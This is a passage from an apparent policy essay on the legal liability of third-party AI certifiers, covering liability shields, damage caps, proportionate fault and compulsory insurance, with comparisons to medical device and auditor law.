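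A shield would also make lenient certificates more valuable. If a vendor expects $500,000 a year in legal claims, a complete shield is worth that much to it, and vendors will favor the certifier that grants one most easily. The bill would have increased the pressure on certifiers to be lenient without penalizing them for giving in.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full approval of a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration protects the manufacturer from many injury claims under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused similar protection to a device that had gone through a quicker clearance procedure. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing a device for full approval and 20 hours for clearance. By comparison, an initial ISO/IEC 42001 audit of the ranking tool's vendor would take about 100 hours and need not include any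 tests of the tool, and the vendor would choose the auditor.

The final wording of SB 813 is therefore the better rule for now. It rewards careful developers because a thorough audit is persuasive evidence, while a superficial one carries little weight after the other side's expert has examined it. If legislators later want a stronger incentive, they could revive the rebuttable presumption, but only for harms within the certificate's scope and only where the injured person can sue the certifier for careless work.

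### Caps, insurance and the supply of certifiers

Even liability for carelessness can ruin a small certifier. When a developer goes bankrupt, as PIP did, the certifier may be the only defendant left, and in many legal systems it can then owe the full damages even though the developer was mostly at fault.

Suppose a certifier charges $20,000 per tool, and a careless certificate can lead to a judgment of $10 million. The average cost per certificate depends heavily on how often this happens:

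| Share of certificates that lead to a judgment | Average cost with no cap | Average cost with a $2 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 in 200 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

Insurance is a minor expense at 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in 200 no certifier charging that fee could stay in business without a cap on liability. Insurers have too little experience of AI certificates to know which row is right, so they are likely to set premiums for a bad case or refuse cover.

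Some certifiers might then leave the market or accept only the safest clients. Others might word their reports so cautiously that nobody could rely on them, or withhold opinions, as accounting firms did under the Digital Services Act. Nonprofit evaluators that charge no fees, such as METR, would be especially exposed because they can't pass the cost of insurance on to developers.

A cap keeps certifiers in business by leaving injured people to bear part of the loss, $8 million in this example. Germany has long capped what auditors of company accounts owe their clients for negligence. According to Langenbucher, Germany raised the caps after Wirecard collapsed in 2020 and removed them for gross negligence, but gave investors no new right to sue. Removing the cap for gross negligence is worth copying, because the remaining cap keeps ordinary mistakes insurable while a certifier that skips the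 tests altogether risks everything it owns.

Another option is to make the certifier pay only its share of the fault. If a court found the certifier 20% responsible for a $10 million loss, the certifier would owe $2 million. This is fairer to certifiers than a flat cap but, like a cap, it leaves injured people without full compensation when the developer is bankrupt.

Compulsory insurance can help fill such gaps if it covers the people harmed. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have appropriate liability insurance, but doesn't specify whether this must cover claims by the public. Langenbucher thinks it is more likely to cover claims by the developer. If so, a person harmed by a wrongly certified face-recognition system might get nothing from a policy that the law required. PIP's own insurance left out some patients because it covered only women who had their operations in France. In 2020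 the EU court found that the EU's ban on discrimination by nationality did not help a German patient who challenged that limit.

Insurance also weakens deterrence, since the insurer pays for the certifier's mistakes. Insurers can restore some of that deterrence by charging careless certifiers more and making them pay the first part of each claim. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* lists "clear liability" among the things that made financial auditing credible, although Fathom supports a liability shield.

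Deliberately false certificates are the hardest case, because insurers normally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing. The certifier then has to bear the loss itself, which helps deter fraud, but a small firm can't pay $10 million in damages. In many countries, compulsory car insurance requires the insurer to pay the injured person even if the driver broke the terms of the policy, and the insurer can then recover the money from the driver. A law on AI certifiers could use the same arrangement, so that an injured person would be paid and the certifier would still owe the money.
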